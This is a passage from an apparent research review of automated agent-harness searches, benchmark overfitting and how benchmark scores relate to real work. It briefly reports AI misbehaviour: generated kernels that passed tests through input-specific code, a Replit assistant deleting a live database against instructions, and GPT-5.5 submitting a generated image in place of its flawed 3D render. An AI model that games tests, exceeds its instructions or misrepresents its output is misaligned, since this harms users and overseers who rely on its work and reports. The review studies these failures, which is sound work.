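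4. The agent reads a summary of every remaining version and the full code of the most promising ones, then writes one new version that combines the compatible ideas.
5. The new version replaces the parent if it passes a stricter set of checks, which include a trial run of the main program.

In one generation, for example, one version reported whether a command had failed, another could read very long output without timing out, and the combined version did both.

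The table gives average gains over the starting agent. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash results come from three searches per method. The Qwen-3.7-Plus results come from three searches for ELITE and one for each of the other methods.

| Model and method | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Darwin | +26.7 (16.0 tasks) | −0.7 (−0.3) | −1.3 (−0.7) |
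| DeepSeek, Huxley-Gödel | +28.3 (17.0 tasks) | +1.3 (+0.7) | +0.7 (+0.3) |
| DeepSeek, ELITE | +25.6 (15.3 tasks) | +9.3 (+4.7) | +5.3 (+2.7) |
| Qwen, Darwin | +16.7 (10 tasks) | +6.0 (+3) | 0.0 (0) |
| Qwen, Huxley-Gödel | +15.0 (9 tasks) | +6.0 (+3) | +8.0 (+4) |
| Qwen, ELITE | +12.3 (7.3 tasks) | +8.7 (+4.3) | +11.3 (+5.7) |

With DeepSeek, the two searches that used scores gained 16 or 17 tasks on SWE-bench Pro and less than one on either of the other two benchmarks. The contrast is weaker with Qwen. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gains carried over to both new benchmarks, where ELITE led it by less than two tasks.

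With DeepSeek, ELITE's average lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified was four tasks, which is larger than the variation between searches. Repeated searches with the same method had a standard deviation of about one task. But all nine DeepSeek agents faced the same 50 problems from only two projects, Django and Sphinx, and repeating the searches doesn't make that sample larger or more varied. Even if one agent solved five tasks that another failed, and failed none that the other solved, a result at least that one-sided would have a 6% probability of occurring by chance.

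Researchers who test their own method usually run the rival systems themselves, and may know less about how to get good results from them. This is less of a concern for the Huxley-Gödel Machine here, because five of its eight creators also worked on ELITE. For ELITE, Ren and colleagues tried three, five, seven and nine proposals per generation, and seven gave the best results on both new benchmarks. The gains on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot were 6.0 and 4.0 points with nine proposals, and 3.3 and −2.7 with three. If the team chose seven after seeing these scores, its main results are also subject to the winner's curse.

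A second comparison found a similar pattern for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Normally, an agent in this system sees the log of one failed task before it edits its own code. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a modified version, can also show the agent its logs from two different tasks, to help it tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or the log of an agent from another lineage that attempted the same task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, ran both systems on about 60 Polyglot tasks with a small Qwen model and the same number of test runs.

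The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent gained 27.1 points on Polyglot, but it scored 3.4 points below the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro and only 1.6 points above it on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has problems in several programming languages. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent gained 42.4 points on Polyglot, 10.0 on Pro and 13.3 on Multilingual. If the two SWE-bench tests had 60 tasks each, which fits the percentages, the Huxley-Gödel agent solved two fewer tasks than the starting agent on Pro and one more on Multilingual, while the Mendel agent solved six more and eight more.

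Both agents kept less than a third of their Polyglot gain on each new benchmark, and the agent that gained more on the search set also transferred better. Liu and colleagues developed the winning method themselves, and they acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent searches. The two agents finished eight tasks apart on SWE-bench Pro. That gap is about two standard errors if their results differ on 16 tasks, so their ranking there is plausible but not certain.

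In Darzi and colleagues' experiments, Huxley-Gödel searches improved results on new tasks from the same benchmark in all four settings. On a different benchmark, the searches had almost no effect in two of three settings and helped moderately in the third.

### Does choosing by score cause the loss?

ELITE gained 25.6 points on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks without access to any scores, so those tasks were a held-out test for ELITE. Ordinary repairs to the starting agent could produce gains of that size, and the other two systems may have found similar repairs. The DeepSeek results therefore don't establish that the score-guided searches overfitted SWE-bench Pro.

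The starting agent seems to have been easy to improve on these tasks. In one run, Ren and colleagues tested the seven separate versions from the first successful generation. Six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, compared with 60.0% for the starting agent, although each had a different main change. Perhaps most of the changes fixed the same defect, or perhaps the starting agent's score was low by chance. If it was low by chance, every method's gain on SWE-bench Pro would be overstated, and so would the contrast with the other benchmarks.

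To study the effect of selection more directly, Ren and colleagues changed parts of ELITE. One variant kept the seven separate versions but, instead of merging them, ran each on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the highest scorer. In two others, a language model read the code and chose one version to keep. The simplest variant made one change per generation and kept it if it passed the checks. Each row except the complete system's is a single search with DeepSeek. The figures are tasks gained or lost.

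| Variant | Used task scores? | SWE-bench Pro (60) | SWE-bench Verified (50) | Polyglot (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest scorer | Yes | +19 | +3 | −1 |
| Model picks one version | No | +14 | +2 | 0 |
| Model compares versions in pairs | No | +15 | +4 | −9 |
| One change per generation | No | +13 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete ELITE, average of three | No | +15.3 | +4.7 | +2.7 |

The first row fits the overfitting explanation. The variant that chose designs by score had the best result on SWE-bench Pro, 91.7%, but did worse than complete ELITE on the other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, however, it trailed complete ELITE by less than two tasks and still did better than the starting agent.

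The fourth row is harder to reconcile with that explanation. This variant gained 13 tasks on SWE-bench Pro and none on the other two benchmarks, which is almost the same pattern as the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines. It used no scores, so fitting to scores can't be the cause. The variant that compared versions in pairs also used no scores, and it lost nine Polyglot tasks. Some repairs matter more on one benchmark than on another. For example, an agent that can edit part of a large file may do much better in a large project but no better on a short exercise.

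The results therefore don't show how much of the failure to transfer comes from selecting designs by score. But a search without scores, such as ELITE, can match score-guided searches on the benchmark that guided them, at least from this weak starting point. ELITE also used only about 80 million tokens per DeepSeek search, compared with 2.1 billion for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 2.9 billion for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

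One ELITE search also started from a stronger agent, the established harness mini-swe-agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 50 of 60 on SWE-bench Pro, from 35 to 39 of 50 on SWE-bench Verified and from 36 to 39 of 50 on Polyglot. Each gain is small enough that luck could account for much of it, but the score rose on all three benchmarks.

### New models

Claims that designs transfer to new models go back to *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu and colleagues), which reported that agents found with one model kept their advantage on others. The Agentic Harness Engineering paper makes similar claims. For Meta-Harness, the main evidence is the average gain of 4.7 points on 200 olympiad problems across five new models. That means each model solved about nine more problems on average.

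The most demanding test changes both the model and the tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues developed their harness with GPT-5.4, then ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, again without extended reasoning. On the 450 held-out tasks, the score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, a gain of about 15 tasks, compared with 40 for GPT-5.4.

Part of that difference is because Claude failed fewer tasks to begin with. With the starting harness, GPT-5.4 failed 218 of the held-out tasks and Claude failed 134. The net gain was 18% of the initial failures for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Claude. The selected harness therefore still seems to have helped Claude, the new model, less relative to its failures, although the difference could be due to chance.

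Claude also gained more on the 50 search tasks (8.0 points) than on the other 450 (3.4 points). Claude had no part in the search, so this could mean the harness contains something specific to those tasks. But a gain of 8.0 points on 50 tasks is only four more tasks solved, which is too few to be sure.

Liu and colleagues evolved harnesses with the Qwen model on 60 SWE-bench Verified problems, then tested them on the same problems with two DeepSeek models. The figures show the number of problems solved.

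| Model | Starting harness | Huxley-Gödel harness | Mendel harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the search) | 41 | 44 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 42 | 45 |

Both harnesses helped the new models more than they helped Qwen, the model they were developed with, so their benefit is not limited to Qwen. However, the test cannot show whether the harnesses are fitted to the 60 tasks, because advice about a particular project could help any model given it.

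The starting harness may also explain the size of the gains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 27 tasks with it, 14 fewer than the small Qwen model. Something in that harness probably suited the DeepSeek models badly, and both searches happened to remove it. If that explains the gain of 15 to 18 tasks, a company whose harness already suited DeepSeek would gain less.

One of ELITE's repairs shows how such a match can matter. The software that reads the model's commands could misread a command with a curly bracket inside single quotation marks, and the new version reads it correctly. This would help a model that often writes commands in that form but make no difference to one that always uses another format. Other changes, such as reporting whether a command failed, should help almost any model.

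Ren and colleagues also tested each of their two models with harnesses found using the other. With Qwen, the ELITE harness from the DeepSeek search did better than the transferred Darwin and Huxley-Gödel harnesses on all three benchmarks. With DeepSeek, the ELITE harness from the Qwen search came first or second on each.

### Do gains accumulate as new tasks arrive?

All of these tests freeze the harness after one search. A company would more likely keep the search running as its engineers bring new kinds of work, hoping that each round builds on the last. If every round raised scores by 10 points on the current group of tasks and by 1 point on all later groups, the harness would start the sixth group 5 points ahead of the original. If every round instead lowered scores on later groups by 1 point, it would start 5 points behind.

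*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* studies this situation and finds that GEPA's gains transferred weakly or negatively. Good results on each group in turn therefore do not guarantee that the agent improves steadily.

ELITE uses no task scores, so Ren and colleagues could test successive agents from one search on SWE-bench Pro without influencing the rest of the search. The first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, a gain of 13 tasks. Four more changes brought it to 86.7%, a net gain of three tasks, with two declines on the way. The score rose more gradually with mini-swe-agent, from 71.7% at the start to 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth.

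Gains are also easier to keep if the system can return to an earlier version. When a variant of ADIAS always continued from its latest agent, the final agent won 41.0% of the ALFWorld test games. The final agent won 75.4% when the system always returned to the agent with the best validation score, and 94.0% when the system chose its starting point based on which problems each earlier agent had solved. The first variant sometimes built on an agent that it had already identified as unsuccessful. These results come from individual searches, but a company that keeps only the current version of its agent would take the same risk.

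## When does searching on a score produce real improvement?

Searching on a score works well when the score is accurate enough to show which designs are better. The search doesn't require a theory of why a design is good, so it can find improvements that engineers would not have thought to try. The strongest examples come from searches for ordinary computer programs, though some searches for agent harnesses have also succeeded under similar conditions.

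### What the true gain depends on

Suppose that one round of a search writes $K$ candidates whose true quality has average $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If the starting design has quality $Q_0$ and everything has a normal distribution, the winner's expected true gain follows from the earlier formulas for evaluation noise ($\sigma$), runs per candidate ($r$), fixed errors ($u$) and the largest of $K$ draws ($\kappa_K$):

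$$(m - Q_0) + \kappa_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+u^2+\sigma^2/r}}$$

More room to improve raises $s$ because candidates can differ more. Detailed feedback raises $m$ because a proposer that is given the reasons an attempt failed writes fewer harmful changes. When scoring takes few resources, the search can test more candidates and run each one more times. Noise has little effect if $s$ is much larger than $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$. A score that closely tracks the goal keeps $u$ small.

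In the earlier example, with $s = 2$ points and $\sigma = 4.5$ points, the top scorer among 20 harnesses was truly 1.5 points better than average. Suppose instead that the candidates are programs scored on speed, with $s = 2\%$ and timing noise of $\sigma = 0.3\%$. The top scorer among 20 would then be about 3.7% faster than average, and almost all of its measured lead would be real. With 500 candidates, the true lead would grow to 6.0% for the programs but only to 2.5 points for the harnesses.

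Experiments directly support two of these conditions. Full traces helped Meta-Harness write better candidates, and SkillOpt-Lite found better skill files when Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 validation runs. The evidence for the others comes mostly from comparing tasks where searches worked with tasks where they did not, and those tasks differ in many other ways.

### Long games

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, which found no held-out gain on Terminal-Bench, reports much better results on games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and must work out from its own moves what the controls do and how to win. Its score on each level it completes depends on how many actions it took compared with a human baseline:

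$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25. Later levels have more weight. Reasoning and inspecting the screen don't count as actions.

The researchers used the 25 public games and allowed 2,000 actions in each. Their fixed harness was VISTA, an existing one for visual games, with its memory switched off. The agent could revise its strategy as it played, but not its harness. In the other versions, the agent changed the harness during the game. One version let it keep notes, and the "full harness" version also let it write tools (small programs it could run), skill files and hooks (rules that run automatically after certain events).

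| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8, score | Levels completed (of 7.3) | GPT-5.6 Terra, score | Levels completed (of 7.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, fixed | 44.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| VISTA without memory, fixed | 43.3 | 4.5 | 21.1 | 3.5 |
| VISTA with notes | 59.3 | 5.4 | 25.9 | 4.6 |
| Full harness | 77.5 | 6.2 | 38.2 | 4.8 |

The full harness scored 79% higher than the fixed version of VISTA with Opus and 81% higher with Terra. The researchers do not report repeated runs, but each game is a separate test. The full harness did better in 19 games and worse in four with Opus, and better in 18 and worse in six with Terra. If the two harnesses were equally good, results at least that one-sided would occur about 0.3% of the time for Opus and 2% for Terra, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

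However, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Compared with VISTA with its notes switched on, as they normally are, the full harness gained 18.2 points (31%) with Opus and 12.3 points (47%) with Terra.

The tools helped Terra in a game that required matching small symbols. It misread the symbols' size and could not compare them reliably by eye. With notes alone, it tried combinations for 1,415 actions and completed one of six levels. With the full harness, it wrote a short program to read the pixels exactly, discovered that symbols could match after rotation or reflection, and completed all six levels in 256 actions. In another game, Opus wrote a program to search for the shortest solution and finished the last level in 20 actions instead of 133.

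Such programs use fewer actions by doing more computation, which does not count toward the score. Opus ran its tools 132 times per game on average, and Terra 197 times. Terra's full harness completed hardly any more levels than the version with notes, so most of its extra score came from using fewer actions. That is an advantage if each action is expensive, as it might be for a robot. But the study matched only the action budgets, so it did not measure the gain of about 80% at equal computation. The study also did not test a version of VISTA with a fixed, general-purpose tool for running code. In many coding agents, writing a helper script is an ordinary part of the task and does not change the harness.

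The second test used five games from EdgeBench, including the dungeon game NetHack and a theme-park simulator. The agent had 12 hours to write a program that plays the game, submit it for a score and improve it. In the version with an evolving harness, a meta agent reviewed the harness after every three submissions or two hours, whichever came first, and the meta agent's time counted towards the 12 hours. Each result is the average of the best scores from two runs.

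The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, gains of 13.3% and 8.5%, or about 11% overall. This is weaker evidence than the ARC-AGI-3 result because the evolving harness did better in only seven of the ten combinations of game and model, and about half of the total gain with Opus came from NetHack. Both methods were also scored by their best result in a run, which favours lucky measurements. With GPT-5.4, the evolving harness was about 8 points behind after two hours and finished 4 points ahead, so it may need a long task to come out ahead.

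The researchers suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that the models can solve. The games are harder, less familiar, and give detailed feedback throughout. This explanation fits the results but is untested. The game experiments also used different starting harnesses and mostly different models, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

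They also tested a different kind of search, in which each harness had to work on only one game. A program that reads the symbols of one puzzle may be useless in the next, but fitting the task closely is an advantage when the agent will be scored on that task. The ability to write tools was common to all 25 games, and people had added it to VISTA. The results therefore support giving agents that ability, but they don't show that a search can find a harness that works on new games.

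### When the program is the product

In EdgeBench, the score measures the game-playing program, which the harness only helps to write. Program search works directly on the program being scored. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Language models then propose edits to earlier programs, much as in a design search.

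In mathematics, the score can be exact. AlphaEvolve searched for a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. It found a method that needs 48, while the best comparable method, from 1969, needs 49. Whether a method gives the right product can be checked exactly, so evaluation noise cannot make a wrong method look right. Across more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

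A lucky result is also more useful in mathematical search than on an agent benchmark. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolves programs that themselves search for a mathematical object. Each program has a fixed time limit and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds. If a program finds a good object by luck, the object is still valid even if the program would never find another, whereas a harness that gets lucky on a benchmark produces only a score.

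Exact scoring may matter more than the details of the search. Gideoni and colleagues tried nine of AlphaEvolve's problems with a simple method in which a model writes programs, is given a random few of those that ran, and writes more. With a budget of $20 per problem, this method matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers described the problem in a better way, every method they ran reached 0.3482.

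The evolutionary search still seems to help on some problems. When Novikov and colleagues removed it from AlphaEvolve, results got worse on both tasks they tested. One task was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, while the simple method reached 438, though probably on a much smaller budget.

Other programs have to work on inputs that the search never used. At Google, AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, using a simulator and records of past workloads. Google tested the rule on recent workloads kept out of the search, then introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements there matched the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. The rule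 only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but not send a job to an unsuitable machine.

Another search changed how Google divides large matrix multiplications into blocks when it trains its Gemini models. Google used half of the matrix sizes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The calculation ran 23% faster on average across all sizes, including those used in the search, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

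### Small speed-ups on graphics chips

In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a team at Nvidia had a coding agent work for seven days on writing a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The kernel computes attention, a central calculation in language models. The agent tried over 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. Any version that gave wrong results scored zero, however fast it was.

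When each word could attend only to earlier ones, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's cuDNN library and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, an openly available kernel. Without that restriction, it was up to 2.4% faster than cuDNN on long texts and matched both to within measurement noise on shorter ones. The team averaged ten repeats of each timing experiment, so they could measure far smaller differences than is possible with an agent benchmark.

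The search and the final test used the same text lengths and settings, so the results do not show how the kernel performs with others. This doesn't matter to a user with exactly those lengths and settings. The agent also adapted the kernel to a related form of attention in about 30 minutes, and the adapted version was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN. The unchanged kernel was not tested on that form of attention.

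Even a precise timing can be misleading. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) re-examined kernels that language models had written in a single attempt. Under the standard test, the best model's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as the ordinary PyTorch versions. With a faster PyTorch setting and hidden correctness tests, the average fell to 0.88. Some kernels had passed the original tests with code written for particular input values. A search guided by the standard test could have favoured such code.

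Measurement mistakes can also hide real gains. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), a timing program paused between trials. The chip slowed down during the pauses, and this led the researchers to withdraw a correct result.

### Which results have outside support?

The mathematical results are the easiest to check, because Google published the objects and methods. Anyone can count the multiplications or confirm that the 593 spheres do not overlap. Gideoni and colleagues also reached AlphaEvolve's bound of 0.3521 independently. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported that researchers outside Google could not repeat the original searches when the company announced AlphaEvolve, because it had not given them access.

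The data-centre and Gemini figures are Google's own. Nvidia also measured its own kernel, though it used the public timing program from FlashAttention-4. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times on Meta's production workloads, which Meta also measured itself.

*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), in which the company Imbue also reports its own results, gives scores of 34% with open-weight models and 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. Running a program on those pairs to test whether it applies the rule takes little compute and can be done repeatedly. But the program may reproduce every example and still give the wrong answer for a new grid, so the score measures the goal less closely than in AlphaEvolve's mathematics.

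### What a harness search would need

ShinkaEvolve has been applied to both kinds of problem, and its success depended on what it had to score. In mathematics, it found valid bounds that matched several of AlphaEvolve's. When it searched for agent designs, noisy scores led it to choose a design that did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote.

A new way to multiply matrices doesn't need to be tested on new requests, and Google could test its scheduling rule on many similar jobs from the same data centres. An agent harness has noisier scores, and it must also work on requests that nobody has written yet.

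Reducing the noise by repetition alone would take a very large number of agent runs. To measure harnesses that differ by 2 points as precisely as the programs in the speed example, a search would have to reduce its noise from 4.5 points to 0.3, which takes 225 runs of the search set for each candidate. With 50 tasks in the set, that is 11,250 agent runs per candidate, more than Darzi and colleagues used for an entire search.

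A search takes less compute if it covers only the parts of a harness that behave like ordinary programs, such as the command-reading software that ELITE repaired. It could test such software on thousands of recorded commands without running the model, and the result would be the same every time. Zeng and colleagues also recommend behaviour checks with results that vary less than task scores. These checks would show that a part works as intended, but not how much it helps the agent.

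The complete harness would still need a test on whole tasks. A company could follow Google's example by searching on its older bug reports and testing on recent ones. It would also need to prevent the search from changing the grader, much as Google's scheduler still decided which machines could run a job. The search would be most likely to succeed while the harness still had serious defects, because fixing them produces gains large enough to measure.

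## How well do benchmark scores predict performance in real work?

An agent can do well on new tasks and new benchmarks and still disappoint its users. The loss is $C - R$, where $C$ is the agent's score on a faultless benchmark and $R$ is its success in real work. Like grading errors in a faulty benchmark, this loss leads to a bad choice of design only if it is larger for some candidates than for others.

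### How benchmark tasks differ from work

An agent on SWE-bench works alone on a problem somebody has already solved. It submits its code once, and nobody uses the result. At a company, the engineer who asks for a fix may not know what is wrong, and may change the request after seeing a first attempt. Colleagues review the fix, and some will have to maintain it for years.

Coding benchmarks also cover a narrow range of tasks. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents inside JetBrains programming tools. They studied the third of these sessions in which the user sent at least three messages, and found that users also asked questions about the code and had the agent plan, review, reorganise and run it, often switching between these tasks within one session. A search that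 scores harnesses only on bug fixes would not detect an improvement in explaining code.

The other two thirds of sessions had only one or two messages, so a benchmark that allows a single request is reasonably realistic in that respect. Slinko and colleagues also found very different mixes of work in three public collections of sessions. They conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone and that benchmark designers should state which use their benchmark represents.

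Even benchmarks for the same kind of work can rank agents differently. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen and Sun, 2026) compares the rankings of eight submissions on two benchmarks that ask agents to make code run faster. The two benchmarks ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions differently. If one submission in such a pair is better for a particular use, at least one of the benchmarks ranks that pair incorrectly for that use.

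Benchmarks also penalize mistakes lightly. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used language models to help inspect logs from four of the benchmarks. They found that some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Under pass-or-fail grading, such a run can score no worse than one in which the agent gives up, but a customer would mind the wrong charge far more.

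### Why an average can hide an unreliable agent

People who use an agent every day need it to succeed repeatedly. Suppose two agents each average 60% on 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40, while the erratic agent solves every task with probability 0.6. If $p_j$ is the success rate on task $j$, the average chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row on the same task is

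$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j^{\,k}$$

The chance of succeeding on all five attempts is still 60% for the steady agent but only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$ for the erratic one. If a shop has the erratic agent update its price list every weekday, the agent will get through a week without a failure about once in 13 weeks. The steady agent would either always succeed at this task or always fail, and the shop would soon know which.

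Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this property as outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2\hat{p}_j - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_j$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed. With very many runs, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.04. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average, because a short series of runs often looks more consistent than it is. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside the success rate.

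Erratic agents are also harder to compare. With exact success rates replacing $\hat{p}_j$, the earlier formula for evaluation noise becomes $\sigma^2 = (1 - C_{\text{out}})/(4n)$. On 50 tasks, the steady agent's score has no noise, while the erratic agent's has a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The two agents can't be distinguished in a search that runs each candidate once per task, because a single pass or fail gives almost no information about how often the agent would succeed.

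Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They measured consistency, tolerance of changed wording and failing tools, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and safety. Over two years, new models became more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The overall reliability score gives equal weight to the first three measures, so a user with other priorities might see a different trend. The researchers left safety out of the score because an average would hide rare disasters, such as an assistant from the company Replit deleting a live database despite instructions not to.

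### Would a maintainer accept code that passes the tests?

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) tested an agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple harness, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, and it passed them in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged into the projects without substantial extra work.

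Four of the 15 passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one got the main function wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, about a third of the time a maintainer needed for a whole task. The agent therefore saved some work, but less than one would expect from the test results alone.

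Four submissions is a small sample. If half of all passing submissions were fit to merge, all four would still be unfit 6% of the time. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than many companies.

In a later METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Five models had written the pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's problems, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and were included to check whether the tests reject good work, which happened on one of 27 problems.

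Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

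METR did not account for the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on 47 human changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even 16 points is a large overstatement. Part of the gap is $B - C$, because some rejected changes did not fix the bug and better tests would have caught them. Other rejected changes worked but were badly written.

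The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a review. METR therefore doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. A harness could supply such prompts, but a search that scores harnesses only by test results wouldn't select for them.

For choosing a design, the average gap between benchmark score and real-world performance matters less than how much that gap varies between agents. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced similar numbers of changes that passed the tests (60, 61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Two harnesses could differ in the same way. If one passes 60% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those changes, it produces 30 usable repairs per 100 tasks. If another passes 55% and maintainers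 accept 60% of those changes, it produces 33, but a search that selects by benchmark score would discard it.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) uses automatic measurements of code to examine which kinds of change contribute to coding scores, including how much of the code they affect. It cautions that these measurements cannot replace evidence about maintainability or developers' effort.

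### Can agents complete whole projects?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance jobs, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in a paper of the same name in October 2025. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's result is at least as good.

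The best agent reached 2.5% at the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder and Import AI's *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation* (2026) both give 16.1% for Fable 5, and Import AI dates the update to July 2026. At either rate, the best agent fell short of the professional on about five projects in six.

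The increase came from both better models and stronger harnesses. The evaluators gave the new models control of a full desktop, over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improved results in practice but doesn't separate its effect from that of the other changes. People designed these harnesses, so the increase doesn't show what an automated search could achieve.

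Human grading is expensive, which makes an automated judge tempting for a search. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens both deliverables in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. It set the judge's threshold using four earlier agents and then applied it to two new models:

| Agents | Automation rate, human evaluators | Automation rate, automated judge |
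|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three, but its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. A search needs only the ranking, so the inflated scores matter less. However, a search selects the candidates the judge scores highest, and some could score well because the judge misses their flaws. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its malformed 3D model. A judge that cannot reliably operate the 3D software would miss this.

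Research is more open-ended than freelance jobs with a fixed brief, because the researcher also has to work out what would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional credit for graphics chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

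The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed technical help only with a bug in the harness. Both papers still got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

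The agents mostly responded to feedback by adding caveats instead of changing the research, and the AI reviewer that read their successive drafts never recommended acceptance. For this kind of work, a benchmark of engineering tasks could accurately predict whether an agent will complete the experiments but not whether it will choose good ones.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers also had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one harness is a less likely explanation, although neither harness was built for research. Experts can also underestimate such agents. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

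### What happens to output in organisations?

Studies of how adopting AI tools affects companies and developers show how much of a gain in one task remains in the final product. They cannot show whether a benchmark score is valid, because they do not compare agents with different scores.

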